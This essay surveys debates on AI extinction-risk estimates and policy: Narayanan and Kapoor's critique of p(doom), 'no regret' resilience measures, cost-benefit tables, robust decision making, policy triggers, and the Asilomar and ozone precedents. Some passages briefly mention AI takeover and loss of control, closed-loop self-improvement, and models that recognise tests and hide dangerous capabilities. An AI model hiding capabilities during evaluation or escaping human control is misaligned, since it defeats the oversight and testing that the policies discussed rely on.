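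In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate, and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers, who form what is called a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

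A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Carlsmith's calculation from six premises looks a little like one, but every probability in it is a personal judgement.

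A forecaster could defend an estimate by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that being good at calling elections doesn't show skill at predicting the arrival of aliens. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which is better.

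The figure of a trillion forecasts overstates the difficulty, because most are needed only to average out luck on questions where the two forecasters follow the same rule. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would probably be enough. But nobody has a thousand questions with known outcomes about events that resemble losing control of AI, so the main point still holds.

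Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, officials who can't explain a probability to the public can't use it to justify a ban on releasing open models, which would impose costs on many companies and users. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss at length why estimates of the risk may be too high, and deliberately leave aside why they may be too low.

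This argument doesn't support their further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Another pointed out that a p(doom) doesn't separate the danger from people's response to it. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity may be close to zero because people would deflect it, but a low chance of extinction is no reason to cancel the deflection.

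### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make resilience the centre of their approach, meaning a society's capacity to deal with shocks and keep working. They describe three groups of "no regret" policies:

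- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press
- building up knowledge and expertise, for example through research funding and transparency rules
- developing direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

Narayanan and Kapoor also support competition and open models, but accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make it easier to watch but would concentrate power. They conclude that a compromise between the two approaches won't work. They want governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

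They restated their case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They estimate that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would gain a few months at most, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. But screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder a bioterrorist whether or not AI had helped.

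Resilience is least convincing as an answer to a quick takeover. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. But resilience might help to prevent extinction. For example, a power grid that resists human hackers would also be harder for a hostile AI system to seize. How much this would help depends on whether the system is weak enough for ordinary defences to stop it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

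Narayanan has since written that governments should consider regulating one case in advance, AI that improves itself in a fully closed loop. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan argues that people can keep control of AI research without approving every task but could lose it in such a loop, and that the loop would be a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Narayanan and Amodei both see a case for rules on AI that builds its own successors, although Narayanan doubts that the loop would produce superintelligence and Amodei fears it could produce AI that nobody can control.

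### The evidence dilemma and unequal costs

The main argument for acting early is that proof may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves rapidly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. (Kapoor was one of the review's writers and Narayanan one of its senior advisers, though the text doesn't commit them to everything in it.)

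Supporters of early action add that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues present this argument and the reply to it. If a country prepares in the 2020s for AI that arrives in 2050, it has spent money early, but it has also gained trained evaluators and better monitoring. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and the country hasn't prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. Critics reply that hasty rules also do harm. They can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted.

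The argument from unequal harms, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. The comparison is fair when someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, but less fair when the harm is finite and its probability is a few per cent.

### A calculation with invented costs

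Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and halves the probability of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units. If the probability without the safeguard is *p*, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × *p* × 100, or 50*p*. It is worth buying if 50*p* is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 2%.

| Estimated probability | Expected loss prevented | Cost of safeguard | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
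| 20% (median of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5% (a median among AI researchers) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.12% (median of the sceptics in the same collaboration) | 0.06 | 1 | −0.94 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both buy the safeguard. So should the least worried member of the concerned group, whose estimate is 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can show that 5% is a better estimate than 20%, but the decision requires only good reason to think that the risk is above 2%, which the sceptics dispute.

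The threshold depends on the costs, which are just as open to dispute. If the catastrophe costs 2,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.1% and even the median sceptic should buy the safeguard. If the catastrophe still costs 100 but the safeguard costs 10, the threshold rises to 20%, and the median member of the concerned group gains nothing from buying it. People also disagree about how to count future generations and the medical treatments that slower progress would delay.

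The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works against whatever goes wrong. If it protects only against a quick takeover, and quick takeovers account for a quarter of the total risk, the threshold rises to 8%. Someone who puts the total risk at 20% should still adopt the safeguard, but someone who puts it at 5% should not. A safeguard might also create a new danger. If restricting AI to a few companies cut the chance of a takeover from 5% to 2.5%, but added 2 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad tyranny, the expected loss would fall by only 0.5, half of what the safeguard cost.

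We can also use the original costs to calculate when to wait for more evidence. Suppose a minister's estimate of 5% reflects an even chance that the true risk is 10% and an even chance that it is zero. Buying the safeguard now has an expected benefit of 1.5. Waiting for researchers to find the answer, then buying only if the risk is real, has an expected benefit of 2, because half the time the minister saves the cost. But the answer might come too late for the safeguard to work. If the chance of that is above 25%, it is better to buy now. Two ministers who agree on a total risk of 5% could disagree about waiting because they expect dangerous AI at different dates.

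### Planning under deep uncertainty

Experts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the causal model or on the probabilities to put into it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for such cases called Robust Decision Making. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They use computers to test the policy against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less often.

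In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule that goes with this method. The rule recommends a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one. The table gives invented costs for three policies.

| Policy | AI becomes dangerous in 2 years | AI becomes dangerous in 15 years | AI never becomes dangerous |
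|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Halt development now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Test, monitor and prepare to halt | 50 | 15 | 5 |

If any loss up to 30 is tolerable, preparing to halt is acceptable in two of the three futures, doing nothing in one, and halting now in none. But someone who wants to avoid the worst result would halt now, because the loss from halting now never exceeds 40. Neither approach requires knowing how likely each future is, but people still have to decide what they can tolerate. Someone who takes the 50 to mean an even chance of extinction will probably not tolerate it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, sees this kind of planning as a way to bring experts, officials and the public back into conversation, a more modest aim than making them agree.

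Several recent plans for AI take this approach. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions that could govern very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes, without trying to win a race or slow it down. Another RAND strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would have the government pay now for tools to verify future agreements and for "break-glass" plans to use in a crisis.

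Much of this overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points AI researchers agree on, also calls for more transparency and reporting from the leading developers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are drafting a joint statement with the "AI 2027" team, whose view of the future is almost the opposite of theirs. These measures are easy to agree on partly because they don't stop anyone from building anything. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency or audits, which both camps support.

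### Triggers

An adaptive plan starts with modest measures and adds stronger ones if events make them necessary. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends combining such plans with tests against thousands of scenarios. The plan needs triggers, which are observable events agreed in advance that set off a stated response. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would lead to a review of any policy that assumes AGI is far away.

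They advise against "trip wires" that set off a major response automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, and no single milestone changed policy much. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This worry is reasonable, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that leads only to a review. As a compromise, the response could begin automatically unless officials publicly decide within a fixed time to stop it.

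Rapid change is a problem for either kind of trigger. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare its response and wants it in force when agents can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. It would have to start preparing when the horizon reached about 17 hours. The horizon was already about 40 hours in November 2026, so it is too late to start on time. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. If he is right, a response that takes a year to prepare has about a one-in-three chance of coming too late. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that observing events and then adjusting may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

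A trigger also fails if nobody notices the event meant to set it off. A model that recognises a test may not reveal a dangerous capability, and triggers that depend on incidents need someone to report them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits even in Europe's legal duty to report. It illustrates the risk of unreported incidents with the breach of the Australian health portal and a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software library service. Governments can reduce this problem by using several indicators and setting low thresholds for some of them, although lower thresholds produce more false alarms.

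People may also see the event and disagree about whether it counts. Anthropic has published a chart of how far AI has automated its work. In September, Narayanan said the line for the fourth level of automation was heading towards 100%, while the fifth level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. A company could say that AI had automated nearly all of its research or none of it, depending on the level it chose. AGI would be an even worse trigger, since Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not know it had been built, even afterwards.

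Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that framing also influences whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a crisis that needs an exceptional response. People have already explained the attack on Hugging Face in at least three ways. Agreeing on a definition beforehand and naming an independent judge would help, because a company that has just crossed a threshold with costly consequences has a strong incentive to dispute what the threshold meant.

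### Asilomar and the ozone layer

Scientists and governments have acted on uncertain dangers before. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had shown that this could happen, but researchers had voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974. The conference recommended that most work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

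Asilomar shows that researchers can adopt precautions before anyone has demonstrated a mechanism for harm, and loosen them as they learn more. But it is a poor guide to enforcement, because most of the researchers depended on public grants, which the government could withdraw, and few had commercial rivals. AI companies have private investors, customers and competitors, and their models, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. We also can't tell from the lack of a disaster whether the Asilomar precautions prevented one.

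Scientists worked out a mechanism for ozone loss before they observed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Scientists expected a gradual loss, but in 1985 a British team reported that springtime ozone over its Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. The models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which make the destruction much faster.

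Scientists had the mechanism right but did not predict the place, size or date of the ozone hole, and they missed the evidence in their data that a threshold had been crossed. Governments still agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had fully settled what caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments later tightened it to a complete phase-out. An adaptive plan for AI would look similar.

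But ozone was an easier problem in several ways. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Anyone with the right instrument could measure the ozone layer, whereas researchers have no single measurement of how close people are to losing control of AI. The ozone layer could also slowly recover once countries stopped releasing the gases, but people who lost control of AI would, by definition, have no clear way to regain it.
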